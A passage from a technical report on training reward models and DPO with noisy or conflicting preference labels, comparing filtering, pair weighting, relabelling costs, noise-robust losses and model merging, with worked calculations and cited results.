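When Zhang and colleagues kept the pairs with the highest divergence instead, training made the model worse. On data from Taobao Live, Alibaba's shopping service, it had a win score of 0.48, where 1 means parity with the starting model. Training on all the data gave 1.33, and the usual selection gave 1.43. They conclude that high-divergence pairs are harmful and should be discarded. But the labels on these pairs mostly conflict with the other criteria, so a model trained only on these pairs would be expected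 to learn preferences that conflict with those criteria too, even if every label were right by its own criterion.

The method depends on Zhang and colleagues' stated assumption that conflicts between criteria come mainly from poor data, not from real trade-offs. Where a trade-off is real, the method removes the pairs that a developer may need most. For example, if an honest answer is less pleasant to read than a flattering one, tone and helpfulness may outweigh honesty, and the method then removes a pair that would have taught the model to be honest.

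### Measuring how much sources conflict

Before choosing a method, a developer can measure the conflict between sources. *Hummer* proposes a score called *alignment dimension conflict*, which works without new labels. It was designed for criteria within one dataset, but each source can take the place of a criterion:

1. Train one reward model on the whole pool and measure its accuracy on held-out pairs from each source.
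2. Make a copy for each source, train that copy further on its source alone, and measure its accuracy on all the other sources.
3. Square every fall in accuracy, count every rise as zero, and average the results over the other sources and then over the copies.

Suppose there are two sources. Further training on the first lowers accuracy on the second by 8 points, and further training on the second lowers accuracy on the first by 4. The score is (64 + 16)/2 = 40.

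With reward models based on Llama 2-7B, the score was 85 for HH-RLHF, 67 for UltraFeedback and 14 for Hummer, which the researchers built to reduce conflict. Squaring exaggerates these differences. If the accuracies are in percentage points, the square roots give typical falls of 9, 8 and 4 points.

The effect on safety was easier to see. The reward model trained on HH-RLHF scored the harmful answer higher on 46% of jailbreak prompts. Further training on the helpfulness half raised this share by 6 points, and further training on the harmlessness half lowered it by 22.5 points.

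A high score does not prove that the standards conflict. A model trained further on one narrow source may forget what it learned from the others. Chance also raises the score, because the score counts falls in accuracy and ignores rises. If the changes were due only to chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the score would average 4.5. A developer can check for both by training another copy further on a random sample of the pool and comparing the falls.

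### Weighting pairs

Dropping a pair is the same as giving it a weight of zero, while an intermediate weight keeps some of its information. The ideal weights calculated earlier depend only on each source's noise rate. Two other methods set weights during training.

The simpler method also comes from *Hummer*. It first samples equally from each criterion. After every 128 training steps, it samples more from criteria on which the reward model's accuracy is below average and less from the others. This reduced Hummer's conflict score from 14 to 11 and raised the model's score on RewardBench from 68.6 to 71.5.

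The method could backfire when some sources are noisier than others. If 40% of a source's labels are random flips, a model that orders every pair correctly will agree with only 60% of its held-out labels. The method would treat this as poor learning and sample more and more from the noisiest source. To avoid that, a developer would have to measure accuracy on audited labels.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learn a weight for each pair from its effect on a reward model's loss on a small, trusted *target set*. They first train the model with all pairs weighted equally. They then trace back through the training steps to calculate how a small change in each pair's weight would have changed the trained model's loss. They raise a pair's weight if doing so would lower the loss, reduce the other weights, and train again.

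The main test used about 155,000 human comparisons from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, as training data. The target set had 6,796 pairs on maths, science and coding, labelled by qualified people or by automatic checks. On new pairs of this kind, the learned weights reduced the loss of a reward model with half a billion parameters from 0.663 to 0.557. A model that scores both answers equally has a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned little useful for these subjects.

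Weighting pairs also worked better than keeping or dropping them whole. Under the same stopping rule, weighting reached a loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best of three selection methods. When the selection methods kept only a small share of the pairs, they favoured those with long preferred answers, which could teach the reward model to judge answers by length.

In another test, similar to the earlier example of mixing a small clean source with a large noisy one, Driss and colleagues combined 45,000 human labels with 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash. The unweighted pool was no better than the human labels alone, but learned weights made it better than either source alone. When they mixed in up to 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users, the learned weights undid the harm in almost all cases.

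The method takes a lot of compute because it repeats the training many times, but Driss and colleagues found two ways to reduce it. They learned weights with the small model and reused them for models of up to 7 billion parameters, and those models still improved. They also learned a formula that predicts a pair's weight from its text, so the formula can weight pairs outside the original training set. The target set can also be small. For every number of target-domain pairs that they tried, it worked best to use 250 to learn the weights and add the rest to the training data.

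These weights reflect relevance as well as accuracy. A correct label on a poem may get a low weight because it doesn't help with maths. The results are for reward model loss, and a language model trained with those reward models might improve by more or less.

### Paying for more labels

A developer with money for more labels can buy them for pairs that already have one or for new pairs. Suppose annotators err independently on 20% of pairs. The probability that at least two of three labels are wrong, making the majority wrong, is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%. Three labels on one pair therefore carry as much information as (1 − 2 × 0.104)² = 0.63 clean labels, or 0.21 per label, compared with 0.36 for a single label on a new pair.

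The comparison has the same result at other noise rates, as long as new pairs are free. If new pairs cost money to produce, it can be better to label existing pairs repeatedly. The last column shows how many times the price of one label a new pair must cost before three labels per pair give more information for the same money.

| Noise rate | Error of a majority of three | Information per label, new pairs | Information per label, three per pair | Cost of a pair at which repeats pay |
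|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.64 | 0.30 | 4.1 labels |
| 20% | 10.4% | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1.7 labels |
| 30% | 21.6% | 0.16 | 0.11 | 1.0 label |
| 40% | 35.2% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.7 labels |

Small savings do not change the answer at 20% noise. If the developer buys a third label only when the first two disagree, the average pair needs 2.32 labels and each label yields 0.27. If every pair gets three labels, giving unanimous pairs more weight than split ones raises the yield per label from 0.21 to 0.22.

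Repeated labels are still worth buying when prompts are scarce, as they may be in medicine or law, where a developer can't easily collect more. They are also worth buying for test sets and audits, which need accurate labels on particular pairs. The earlier test for criteria conflict needs repeated labels too.

Relabelling can also be almost as useful as labelling new pairs when it targets doubtful labels. In the earlier example, 15 of the 35 labels that contradicted the reward model were wrong, so these labels were nearly worthless. If an expert with a 5% error rate relabels one of those pairs, the gain is equivalent to about 0.79 clean labels, compared with 0.81 if the same expert labels a new pair.

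The quality of the new labels depends heavily on the information and tools annotators have. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared three ways for people to check pairs, starting from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0. Showing annotators only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer to each prompt needed, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines, code execution and help from other models.

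In a related test, filtering with an ensemble of language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for human curation. Showing the models similar pairs that people had labelled improved their result by 0.9 points.

The Skywork team used both people and models to curate 40 million pairs. After a first stage with human labels, they kept the pairs whose labels matched their reward model's predictions and used language models guided by human examples to judge the others. In an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model, while adding curated pairs did.

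They also tried reversing the labels that their process had rejected. An 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks when trained on the 26 million accepted pairs, and 88.6 when they added reversed pairs from the 14 million discarded ones. By the earlier calculation, reversal should help only if most of the rejected labels were wrong, so this result supports the accuracy of their process. The support is weaker if the benchmarks favor the same kinds of responses as the language models that did the curating.

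### Leaving out a whole source

Leaving out a whole dataset takes little work and no judgement about individual pairs, but it also discards the dataset's useful pairs. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, training Llama on Code-Preference-Pairs alone lowered its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 60 to 53, but gave the best result of the five datasets on the coding test HumanEval, 71% against 67% for TuluDPO. A developer choosing datasets by overall average would have rejected Code-Preference-Pairs. Training on UltraMix, which includes the best-scoring part of that dataset, came close to its coding result.

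Research on recommendation systems suggests that keeping the sources whose annotators most resemble a target group of users is not always the best way to serve that group. In *Data Mixing for Group Preference Heterogeneity in Collaborative Filtering*, Liu, Kiyohara and Dean studied how adding data from other groups affects predictions for a target group, and proved that the most similar groups are not necessarily the most useful. In their experiments on standard datasets, optimising the mix did not reliably improve the match with the target group's preferences.

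Liu and colleagues explain that, at the usual model size, the groups did not differ enough for the mix to matter. Mixing could help in very small models, which have to compress everyone's tastes into a few numbers. It might also matter more for a reward model that gives each answer one score for all users, since that too compresses their tastes, but the comparison is speculative. The finding is a reason to test a mix on the target group's own labels before optimising it.

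### Whether filtering removes minority preferences

All these methods favour labels that agree with a reward model, the other criteria, or a target set. The main objection is that a filter may be biased and treat a minority's considered preference as a mistake. In the earlier necklace example, 30% of the labels came from people who favoured the long answer. A filter model that had learned the majority's preference would remove all of those labels, so the next model would train on unanimous labels even though the annotators were divided.

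The usual tests would not reveal this. If the judge that computes the win rate favors the same kinds of responses as the filter, removing the minority's labels will look like an improvement.

One argument for filtering is that many labels are not a matter of taste. If an annotator prefers an answer because they missed a false claim or code that doesn't run, the label is a mistake, whoever the annotator is. The Skywork annotators had to use a search engine for factual claims and run code to check it. This argument supports filtering well on questions with checkable answers, but it does not cover length, tone or political topics.

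Keeping every label gives the minority some protection. They can also reply that a reward model with one score per answer still learns the majority's order, but the minority's labels limit how strongly it prefers the majority's answer. With all the labels, training on the necklace pair gives a reward gap of 0.6, and the language model will still write long answers fairly often. Without the minority's labels, nothing in the data limits the gap, and long answers may almost disappear.

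Another possible defence is to mark contested pairs and treat them differently. In the first stage of data curation, the Skywork team recorded how controversial each pair was and gave annotators separate guidelines for different levels of controversy. But about 5 million pairs in the dataset had no such record. They passed a later automatic check, which kept a pair only if its label agreed with a reward model trained on the human-verified labels.

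A developer can test whether a filter is removing mistakes or a group's standard by comparing how often it rejects each group's labels. Suppose it rejects 40% of one group's labels and 20% of another's on the same pairs. If members of the first group agree with each other as often as members of the second, they are probably no more careless, and the filter is removing their standard. A more direct test is to ask members of the first group to relabel a sample of the rejected pairs. If they repeat the original labels, the developer should keep those pairs and record which group labeled them.

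## Training with a loss that allows for wrong labels

A developer who can't tell which labels are wrong may still know roughly how many are. The developer can then change the loss so that wrong labels do less harm, instead of removing pairs before training. Two early variants of DPO use one noise rate for all pairs, while newer ones look for suspect pairs during training.

### Two corrections for a known noise rate

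L(w, l) is the DPO loss on a pair as labelled, and L(l, w) is the loss on the same pair with the label reversed. If m is the implicit reward gap in favour of the labelled answer, then L(w, l) = −log σ(m) and L(l, w) = −log σ(−m).

Conservative DPO, or cDPO, which Luo and colleagues trace to a 2023 note by Mitchell, averages the two:

L_cDPO = (1 − ε) L(w, l) + ε L(l, w).

Label smoothing sets the target preference for the labelled answer to 1 − ε instead of 1. At ε = 20%, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.4, and it pushes larger gaps back down. A single wrong label therefore can't drive the model to an extreme preference, and a rough guess at ε is enough to prevent this.

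However, cDPO adds to the shrinkage that flips cause. In the earlier example, a 10% flip rate shrank a true gap of 2 to 1.4. Training on the same labels with cDPO at ε = 10% shrinks it further, to 1.1.

The robust DPO of Chowdhury and colleagues, or rDPO, removes the shrinkage. It uses a new loss, L̂, whose average over random flips equals the ordinary loss on the true label. A pair keeps its true label with probability 1 − ε and gets the opposite one with probability ε, so L̂ has to satisfy

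(1 − ε) L̂(w, l) + ε L̂(l, w) = L(w, l)

(1 − ε) L̂(l, w) + ε L̂(w, l) = L(l, w).

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, eliminates L̂(l, w) and leaves

L̂(w, l) = [(1 − ε) L(w, l) − ε L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε).

With enough data, minimising this loss gives the same model as clean labels would, and the gap in the example returns to 2. This is guaranteed only if the loss uses the true value of ε and every pair has the same chance of a flip, whatever its content.

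A third option is to minimise −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)], where p = σ(m) and ε is the rate at which labels are flipped. The term in brackets is the probability of seeing the given label. Luo and colleagues point out that this loss is the exact negative log-likelihood, and that cDPO minimises an upper bound on it.

Xu and colleagues compare such losses by the weight each gives to a pair's gradient. Plain DPO gives a weight of 1 − p. cDPO subtracts ε from this weight, and rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to it. At ε = 20%, the weights are 1 − p for DPO, 0.8 − p for cDPO and about 1.33 − p for rDPO.

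| Gap in favour of the labelled answer | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.34 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.02 |

The rDPO column shows how the correction works. Suppose the model favours the better answer by a gap of 2. The four in five labels that are correct push the model further toward that answer with a weight of 0.45, while the one in five that are wrong push it toward the worse answer with a weight of 1.21. The net push toward the better answer is 0.8 × 0.45 − 0.2 × 1.21 = 0.12, the same as plain DPO would give with clean labels.

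That balance needs many labels on similar pairs. On a single label, rDPO's weight never reaches zero, so the loss keeps widening the gap without limit, even if the label is wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO takes larger steps than DPO in the wrong direction on flipped pairs, and they rely on most labels being correct. Averaging over labels gives little protection when a model is large enough to memorise individual pairs.

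The exact likelihood gives almost no weight to a label that the model strongly contradicts. This limits the effect of wrong labels when the model is right, but if the model is wrong about some kind of pair, it will be slow to learn from the correct labels.

Luo and colleagues tested the corrections in a simulation with a known true reward. They measured error as the distance between the estimated and true parameters, divided by the size of the true parameters. With 30% of labels flipped at random, the error was 0.73 for plain DPO, 0.76 for cDPO and 0.44 for rDPO. cDPO was worse than plain DPO at every flip rate, as the double shrinkage implies. With no flips, assuming noise raised the error from 0.16 for plain DPO to 0.45 for rDPO. The direction of the estimated parameters, which determines how the model orders answers, was nearly the same for every method, so against random flips the corrections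 mainly restore the size of the reward gaps.

### One noise rate for a pool

In the earlier pool, source A has 10,000 pairs with 10% noise and source B has 50,000 pairs with 40% noise, so the overall noise rate is 35%. The table gives the coefficients that rDPO applies to the two losses, first using the overall rate for both sources and then using each source's own rate.

| Correction | Coefficient of L(w, l) | Coefficient of L(l, w) |
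|---|---|---|
| Both sources, at the shared 35% | 2.17 | −1.17 |
| Source A, at its own 10% | 1.125 | −0.125 |
| Source B, at its own 40% | 3 | −2 |
| Source A, own rate, weighted | 0.72 | −0.08 |
| Source B, own rate, weighted | 0.12 | −0.08 |

The shared rate overcorrects A and undercorrects B. If both sources contain the same kinds of pairs, the two errors cancel and training still recovers a true gap of 2. But sources usually have their own prompts, so the errors remain. For pairs found only in B, training estimates a true gap of 2 as 1.1. For pairs found only in A, the correction implies that flawless annotators would choose the better answer about 150% of the time. No gap can produce that rate, so the loss has no minimum and the estimated gap grows until training stops.

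Using each source's own rate removes this bias but amplifies B's noise. When two answers are close, each label shifts the gap by ½/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.6 for a label from A and 2.5 for one from B. Each label from B therefore has more influence despite being less reliable, and there are five times as many of them. Under the earlier assumptions, the pool is worth only about 2,800 clean labels, compared with 5,400 at a single shared rate and 6,400 for A alone.

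Multiplying each source's loss by (1 − 2ε)² solves the problem. A label's push becomes ½(1 − 2ε), which is proportional to the ideal weights calculated earlier. The pool is then equivalent to 8,400 clean labels. The last two rows of the table show the resulting coefficients.

The weights also limit the harm from an imprecise audit. If B's true rate is 40% but the audit finds 45%, the unweighted coefficients rise from 3 and −2 to 5.5 and −4.5, so B's labels dominate even more. The weighted coefficients instead fall to 0.055 and −0.045, and the only harm is that the developer gets less information from B than it could.

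### Losses that look for suspect pairs

Xu and colleagues' FA-DPO gives each pair its own flip probability in the exact likelihood, whereas a noise rate for each source treats all of the source's pairs alike. A logistic regression predicts the flip probability from the average and difference of the two answers' lengths, probabilities under the model and implicit rewards. Training starts with a warm-up because networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels. It then alternates between updating the language model and updating the regression. If a pair's flip probability exceeds one half, the gradient reverses and the model learns the opposite label.

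The method is consistent if the regression describes the flips correctly. Xu and colleagues tested it with flips that depended on features such as length, which suits that assumption. Replacing p with 1 − p and ε with 1 − ε leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the labels alone can't show whether annotators mislabel pairs with long answers or actually have the opposite preference on them.

CompassDPO, by Liu and colleagues, allows for wrong labels without estimating flip probabilities. After the first 30% of training, it finds the pairs in each batch whose loss would fall most if their labels were reversed. It replaces part of their loss with the loss for the reversed label, up to a fixed total for the batch. It then pulls the largest remaining losses towards a threshold, which limits the influence of extreme pairs without discarding them.

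Liu and colleagues compared the methods on the original labels of PKU-SafeRLHF. The table gives win rates and, in brackets, the share of test prompts that led to an unsafe answer.

| Loss | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% (57.1%) | 69.2% (26.6%) | 75.8% (20.6%) |
| cDPO | 45.3% (60.3%) | 59.5% (37.9%) | 67.7% (31.8%) |
| rDPO | 46.5% (57.8%) | 82.1% (6.6%) | 82.7% (4.5%) |
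| Dr. DPO | 57.4% (17.0%) | 82.5% (4.4%) | 88.9% (2.0%) |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% (13.0%) | 84.0% (4.5%) | 90.2% (1.6%) |

CompassDPO had the highest win rate on every model, but it beat Dr. DPO, an earlier loss that guards against worst-case noise, by only 1 to 3 points.

The large gains from rDPO on Llama and Qwen may have little to do with wrong labels. rDPO keeps updating the model on pairs it already orders correctly, so it changes the model more in the same number of steps. cDPO limits how much the model changes, and it did worse than plain DPO on both models. A developer could separate the effect of larger changes from the effect of correcting for wrong labels by adding a plain DPO run with more steps or a higher learning rate.

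PLC-DPO, by Cho and colleagues, treats each label as a mixture of correct, reversed, and tied. It standardizes the pair's current reward gap using the running mean and standard deviation over recent batches. A high result gives more weight to the ordinary loss, a low one to the reversed loss, and one near zero to a loss that discourages any large gap. Training begins with plain DPO, and the correction is strongest where one possibility clearly dominates.

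In a test on UltraFeedback with Qwen2.5-7B, PLC-DPO won 58.8% of comparisons against plain DPO, and cDPO won 48.6%. Cho and colleagues also list a baseline called rDPO, but the paper they cite for it is about answer length, so this rDPO may not be the correction derived above. Removing the reversed loss from PLC-DPO lowered the average win rate of a smaller model from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the tie loss lowered it only to 57.6%. All of these results come from single runs.

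Subtracting the average gap could cause problems when datasets are pooled. Suppose the average gap is 1, and the model agrees with a label by a gap of 0.2. The adjusted gap is −0.8, which counts as evidence that the label is reversed. A noisy source, or one with many close pairs, will tend to have smaller gaps than a clean one, so PLC-DPO may reverse more of its correct labels. Calculating the average separately for each source would be a simple remedy to test.

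Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, gives each pair a reliability weight from 0 to 1. A weight of 1 gives plain DPO, ½ makes the label uninformative, and 0 reverses it. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the model contradicts the label by more than a set amount. That amount is measured in standard deviations of the gaps, without first subtracting the average gap. With the settings used for language models, no weight falls below 0.54, so the method reduces the influence of suspect labels but never reverses them.

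Luo and colleagues prove a limit that applies to all these methods. Suppose the true reward gap d is known, and a label is as likely to be flipped as not. The best possible test for a flip, given that one label, is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 27% at a gap of 1 and 12% at a gap of 2. When the gap is small, one label therefore isn't enough to reliably distinguish a flipped label from an unflipped one that favors the lower-reward response. Finding every flip among n pairs requires gaps of about log n, or nearly 10 for a dataset of 20,000.

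For reward models, Pan and colleagues use *optimal transport*, which measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. Their method, SelectiveRM, works with scores for single answers. It matches each labelled answer to one of the model's predictions, with a penalty equal to the distance between the two texts' embeddings plus the difference between the labelled and predicted scores. If an answer is labelled bad but the model scores similar answers highly, every match has a large penalty, because the answer has to match either a similar text with a different score or a distant text with the same score.

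The method matches only a share κ of the data and leaves out the poorest matches. In a small synthetic example, setting κ to 0.6 excluded every wrong label. The developer has to choose κ, which amounts to guessing the noise rate. Pan and colleagues report better results than existing methods on several benchmarks, and prove a tighter bound on the model's error. But the bound covers only the data the method keeps, so it doesn't limit the error on the kinds of answers the method excludes.

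### Why RW-DPO beat training on clean labels

Luo and colleagues also ran the flip experiment described earlier with the robust losses, supplying the true flip rate to cDPO and rDPO. As before, a score of 50% means the model is as good as one trained with plain DPO on the original labels.

| Loss | Win rate, 10% flips | Win rate, 20% flips | Win rate, 30% flips | Accuracy on clean pairs, 30% flips |
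|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% | 66.9% |
| rDPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% | 61.2% |

Plain DPO fell to 34.5% at the highest flip rate, so rDPO recovered about a third of the drop and cDPO made it worse. RW-DPO beat clean-label training at every flip rate. Its apparent improvement as flips increased is within the variation between runs, since the standard deviation at the 30% flip rate was 2.9 points over three seeds.

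Finding the flipped labels explains only part of this. With 30% of labels flipped, RW-DPO reduced the weight of 18% of the pairs, and half of those had correct labels. About 70% of the flipped pairs kept their full weight. Removing every down-weighted pair would have lowered the noise rate only from 30% to 26%. Down-weighting affects training more than this small drop suggests, because these pairs have the strongest gradients, but it should not make training on flipped labels work better than training on clean ones.

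PLC-DPO did equally well, although Luo and colleagues found that its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. They calculated the corrections from the final model, which may have memorised many wrong labels by then. Cho and colleagues found that the corrections were better targeted in their own test with 20% of labels flipped, where the weight on the reversed loss averaged 0.47 for flipped pairs and 0.20 for the others.

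Much of the advantage was present before anyone flipped a label. On the original data, RW-DPO scored 52.8% and PLC-DPO 53.8%. This may be because the original labels contain mistakes, which the methods also correct. When Cho and colleagues checked 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs with a Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model, it disagreed with 22.9% of the labels. Given one label that the reward model disagreed with and one that it agreed with, PLC-DPO put more weight on reversing the first about 78% of the time.

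That project also supplied the judge for the win rates in both papers. The corrections may therefore have moved the trained model towards the judge's preferences, which would raise its win rate even where the original labels were right. The last column of the table is consistent with this, since the two methods with the highest win rates ordered the fewest clean test pairs correctly. Plain DPO on the original labels had an accuracy of 66.7%. The lower accuracy doesn't matter if the judge is right about most of the disputed labels. Otherwise, the higher win rates overstate how much these methods improved the model.

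PLC-DPO's advantage over plain DPO is smaller with a different judge. On 200 prompts from AlpacaEval 2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the Qwen2.5-7B model trained with PLC-DPO 56.75% of the time, while the Skywork judge preferred it 61.4% of the time on that benchmark. The margin of error for 200 prompts is about 7 points, so Claude's result is barely distinguishable from an even split.

The judge's preferences can't fully explain the advantage, because it varies with the training data even though the Skywork judge stayed the same. Averaged over seven test sets, Qwen2.5-7B trained with PLC-DPO beat the version trained with plain DPO on the same unflipped data 63% of the time for UltraFeedback, but only 48% for Nectar-60k and 50% for ORPO-mix-40k. Cho and colleagues consider the latter two datasets comparatively clean, which supports the view that UltraFeedback has mistakes to correct. Yet the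 win rate was 71% for HH-Golden, whose labels were easy to predict in the earlier experiments. The newer losses may also help by reducing overfitting in DPO, even where few labels are wrong.

RW-DPO's robustness to flipped labels also depends on training length. After one pass through the data, its win rate against the same clean-label model fell from 46.2% to 31.6% as flips increased. The win rate became stable across flip rates only with the second pass. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the reward gaps, which become a better guide to wrong labels as the model learns.

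### Modelling how strongly people prefer an answer

MixDPO, the method of Imai and colleagues that lets β vary, leaves every label as it is. Its loss averages over a distribution of β before taking the logarithm:

L_MixDPO = −log E_β[σ(βΔr)],

where Δr is the difference between the two answers' log-probability ratios. Training learns the distribution along with the language model. Imai and colleagues use either a log-normal distribution, which they approximate with 16 random draws per update, or a gamma distribution, for which the average has an exact formula.

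This also reduces the influence of labels that the model strongly contradicts. When the gap at the average β is −5, plain DPO gives the label a weight of 0.99. If β is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8 times that average, the weight falls to 0.15. Under the wider distribution, the label could plausibly come from someone with a weak preference who might have chosen either answer, so it changes the model less.

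With Pythia-2.8B, MixDPO outperformed plain DPO by 11.2 points overall. The largest gains were on datasets where the learned distribution was widest. On PRISM, which records annotators' backgrounds, MixDPO also widened the average gap between preferred and rejected answers when every demographic group was weighted equally. These tests used real disagreement rather than artificially flipped labels, but they compared MixDPO only with plain DPO, so they don't show whether it is better than correcting labels.

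β is always positive, so MixDPO can represent people who care more or less about brevity but not people who want the opposite. In the necklace example, it would still have to give one order for the short and long answers.

### When a second standard looks like noise

Most of the evidence for these losses comes from artificially flipped labels in one dataset at a time. Cho and colleagues used several datasets but trained on each separately. When datasets are pooled, noise rates differ by source, and some labels contradict each other because the sources applied different standards. Deliberate flips are harder still to handle. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes removing or down-weighting the pairs whose reversal would change training most.

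Methods that detect flips flag labels that contradict what the model has learned from the rest. When a second source consistently follows a different standard, there may be no such labels, or they may come from the wrong source. In the earlier example with sources of 10,000 and 50,000 pairs, the larger source's standard gets 77% of the disputed labels, so plain DPO settles at a gap of 1.2 in its favour. The smaller source's labels then look like errors, and the loss reduces their weight or reverses them. If the sources are equal in size, the gap is near zero and both sets of labels look like close calls. If each source has its own prompts, the model can fit both standards, and neither source's labels stand out.

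Luo and colleagues simulated a related problem by flipping labels mainly on pairs with a feature unrelated to the true preference. With 20% of labels flipped, the direction of the learned parameters was off by 24 degrees for plain DPO and 22 degrees for RW-DPO. With 40% flipped, it was off by about 58 degrees for every method. RW-DPO starts from a plain DPO model, which such flips have already skewed, and then uses that model to assess the labels.

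The weight PLC-DPO gives its tie category rises only slightly with human disagreement. On MultiPref, Cho and colleagues found that this weight averaged 0.08 when annotators were unanimous, 0.09 when they diverged and 0.10 when most called a tie. These differences are too small for a developer to use to pick out the pairs on which two standards conflict.

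## When merging trained models cancels label noise and when it adds it up

Robust losses apply during training, so a developer who already has one finished model per source would have to retrain to use them, and may no longer have the data. The developer can still merge the models, which can cancel part of the label noise or make it worse, depending on what the models learned and which errors they share.

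### Averaging and adding task vectors

Suppose n models all started from the same weights θ₀, and let τᵢ be the task vector of model i. The merged model has the weights

θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ).

Setting λ = 1/n averages the models, and λ = 1 adds their task vectors at full strength.

In a simple model of noise, each task vector is a signal plus an error, τᵢ = sᵢ + eᵢ. The signal is the change that error-free training would have produced. The error comes from flipped labels and from chance events in training. Take a single direction in the space of weights, such as one that makes answers shorter. Along it, the errors average zero and have variance σ², and any two models' errors have correlation ρ. The average of n errors then has variance

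(1/n²)[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If all the models learned the same objective, they share one signal s, which averaging leaves unchanged. Averaging four models with independent errors halves the standard deviation of the error, σ, so the signal-to-noise ratio s/σ doubles. If the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ = 0.5, the ratio rises only to 1.26 times its single-model value, and adding more models can't raise it above 1.41 times that value.

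If each of the n models learned a different objective, only one carries the signal for any given objective. Averaging the models divides that signal by n but divides independent errors by only √n, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of √n. With four models, the ratio halves if the errors are independent and falls to 0.32 of its original value if their correlation ρ is 0.5. Adding the task vectors instead of averaging them gives the same ratios, because it makes both the signal and the error n times as large.

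The table gives the merged model's signal-to-noise ratio as a multiple of a single model's.

| Models merged | Same objective, ρ = 0 | Same objective, ρ = 0.5 | Different objectives, ρ = 0 | Different objectives, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.26 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 3.46 | 1.36 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

"Noise accumulation" fairly describes the last two columns, which are the closer match for RESM, Yang and colleagues' method for merging models trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Even in those columns, the fall reaches its full size only if every model's errors spread into the directions that matter for the other objectives. If flipped harmlessness labels affect only how a model handles harmful requests, they don't add to the error in its honesty.

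### Which errors the models share

Two models trained on the same labels share any flipped labels. In the simple model, if two training sets of equal size have half their labels in common, the errors that label noise causes in the two trained models have a correlation of 0.5. If the sets are identical, the correlation is 1, and averaging the models removes only the differences between training runs, such as those caused by the order of the data. Sources labelled by the same judge model can also share errors even if they have no pairs in common, and averaging does not reduce those errors.

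Before merging, a developer can roughly estimate how much the models' errors overlap by testing each model on the same set of preference pairs with trusted labels. Merging may cancel errors the models make on different pairs, but probably not errors they make on the same ones.

When the sources share an objective but no labels, averaging models gives the same result in the simple model as pooling equally large and equally noisy sources. It gives a different result when sizes differ, because each model has the same influence however many labels it learned from. With the earlier sources A (10,000 pairs, 10% noise) and B (50,000 pairs, 40% noise), and for close comparisons, the average of the two models is worth

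(0.8 + 0.2)² / (1/10,000 + 1/50,000) ≈ 8,300 clean labels.

The unweighted pool was worth 5,400, and the best possible weighting was worth 8,400. Averaging comes close to the best because it gives each of A's labels five times the influence of each of B's, and the ideal ratio is four.

That result depends on the source sizes in the example. If the clean source has the 50,000 pairs and the noisy one has the 10,000, averaging the models still gives 8,300, but the unweighted pool gives 29,400 and the clean source alone gives 32,000. Weighting each task vector by n(1 − 2ε), where n is the size of its source and ε the noise rate, gives the best result in both cases.

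These figures are only a guide because real training is not linear. Because a network has many layers, averaging the weights of each layer does not average the final outputs. The effect of a flipped label on the weights also depends on what the model has already learned from other labels.

### Averaging reward models trained on the same flips

The best-known test of averaging under label noise used models trained on the same flipped labels. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) trained several reward models on one dataset of Reddit post summaries and averaged their weights. As far as they knew, this was the first strategy to tackle corrupted labels by combining models trained on the same dataset. The runs differed in data order, learning rate, dropout and, in some cases, starting checkpoint.

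Averaging worked because the runs shared their pre-training. Ramé and colleagues found that averaging the weights of two reward models, in any proportion, gave a model at least as accurate as the average of their accuracies weighted in the same proportions. They note that this does not hold for networks trained from scratch, even when they start from the same random weights.

The corruption test reversed 25% of the training labels, then compared averaging the weights of two reward models with *ensembling*, which keeps both models and averages their scores. The figures below are approximate because the results appear as plots.

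The reward models ordered about 77% of held-out validation pairs correctly, so a model that had memorised nothing should agree with about 23% of the reversed labels. The models in the main example agreed with nearly half of them, so they had memorised many. Across the pairs of models tested, averaging weights reduced this agreement by up to about 6 percentage points compared with ensembling. Weight averaging was also slightly worse than ensembling on correctly labelled training pairs and slightly better on new pairs.

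The reduction is real but small. On a harder test set, with summaries written by other models, reversing a quarter of the labels cut accuracy from about 76% to 71%. In the main example, averaging two models recovered less than one of those five points.

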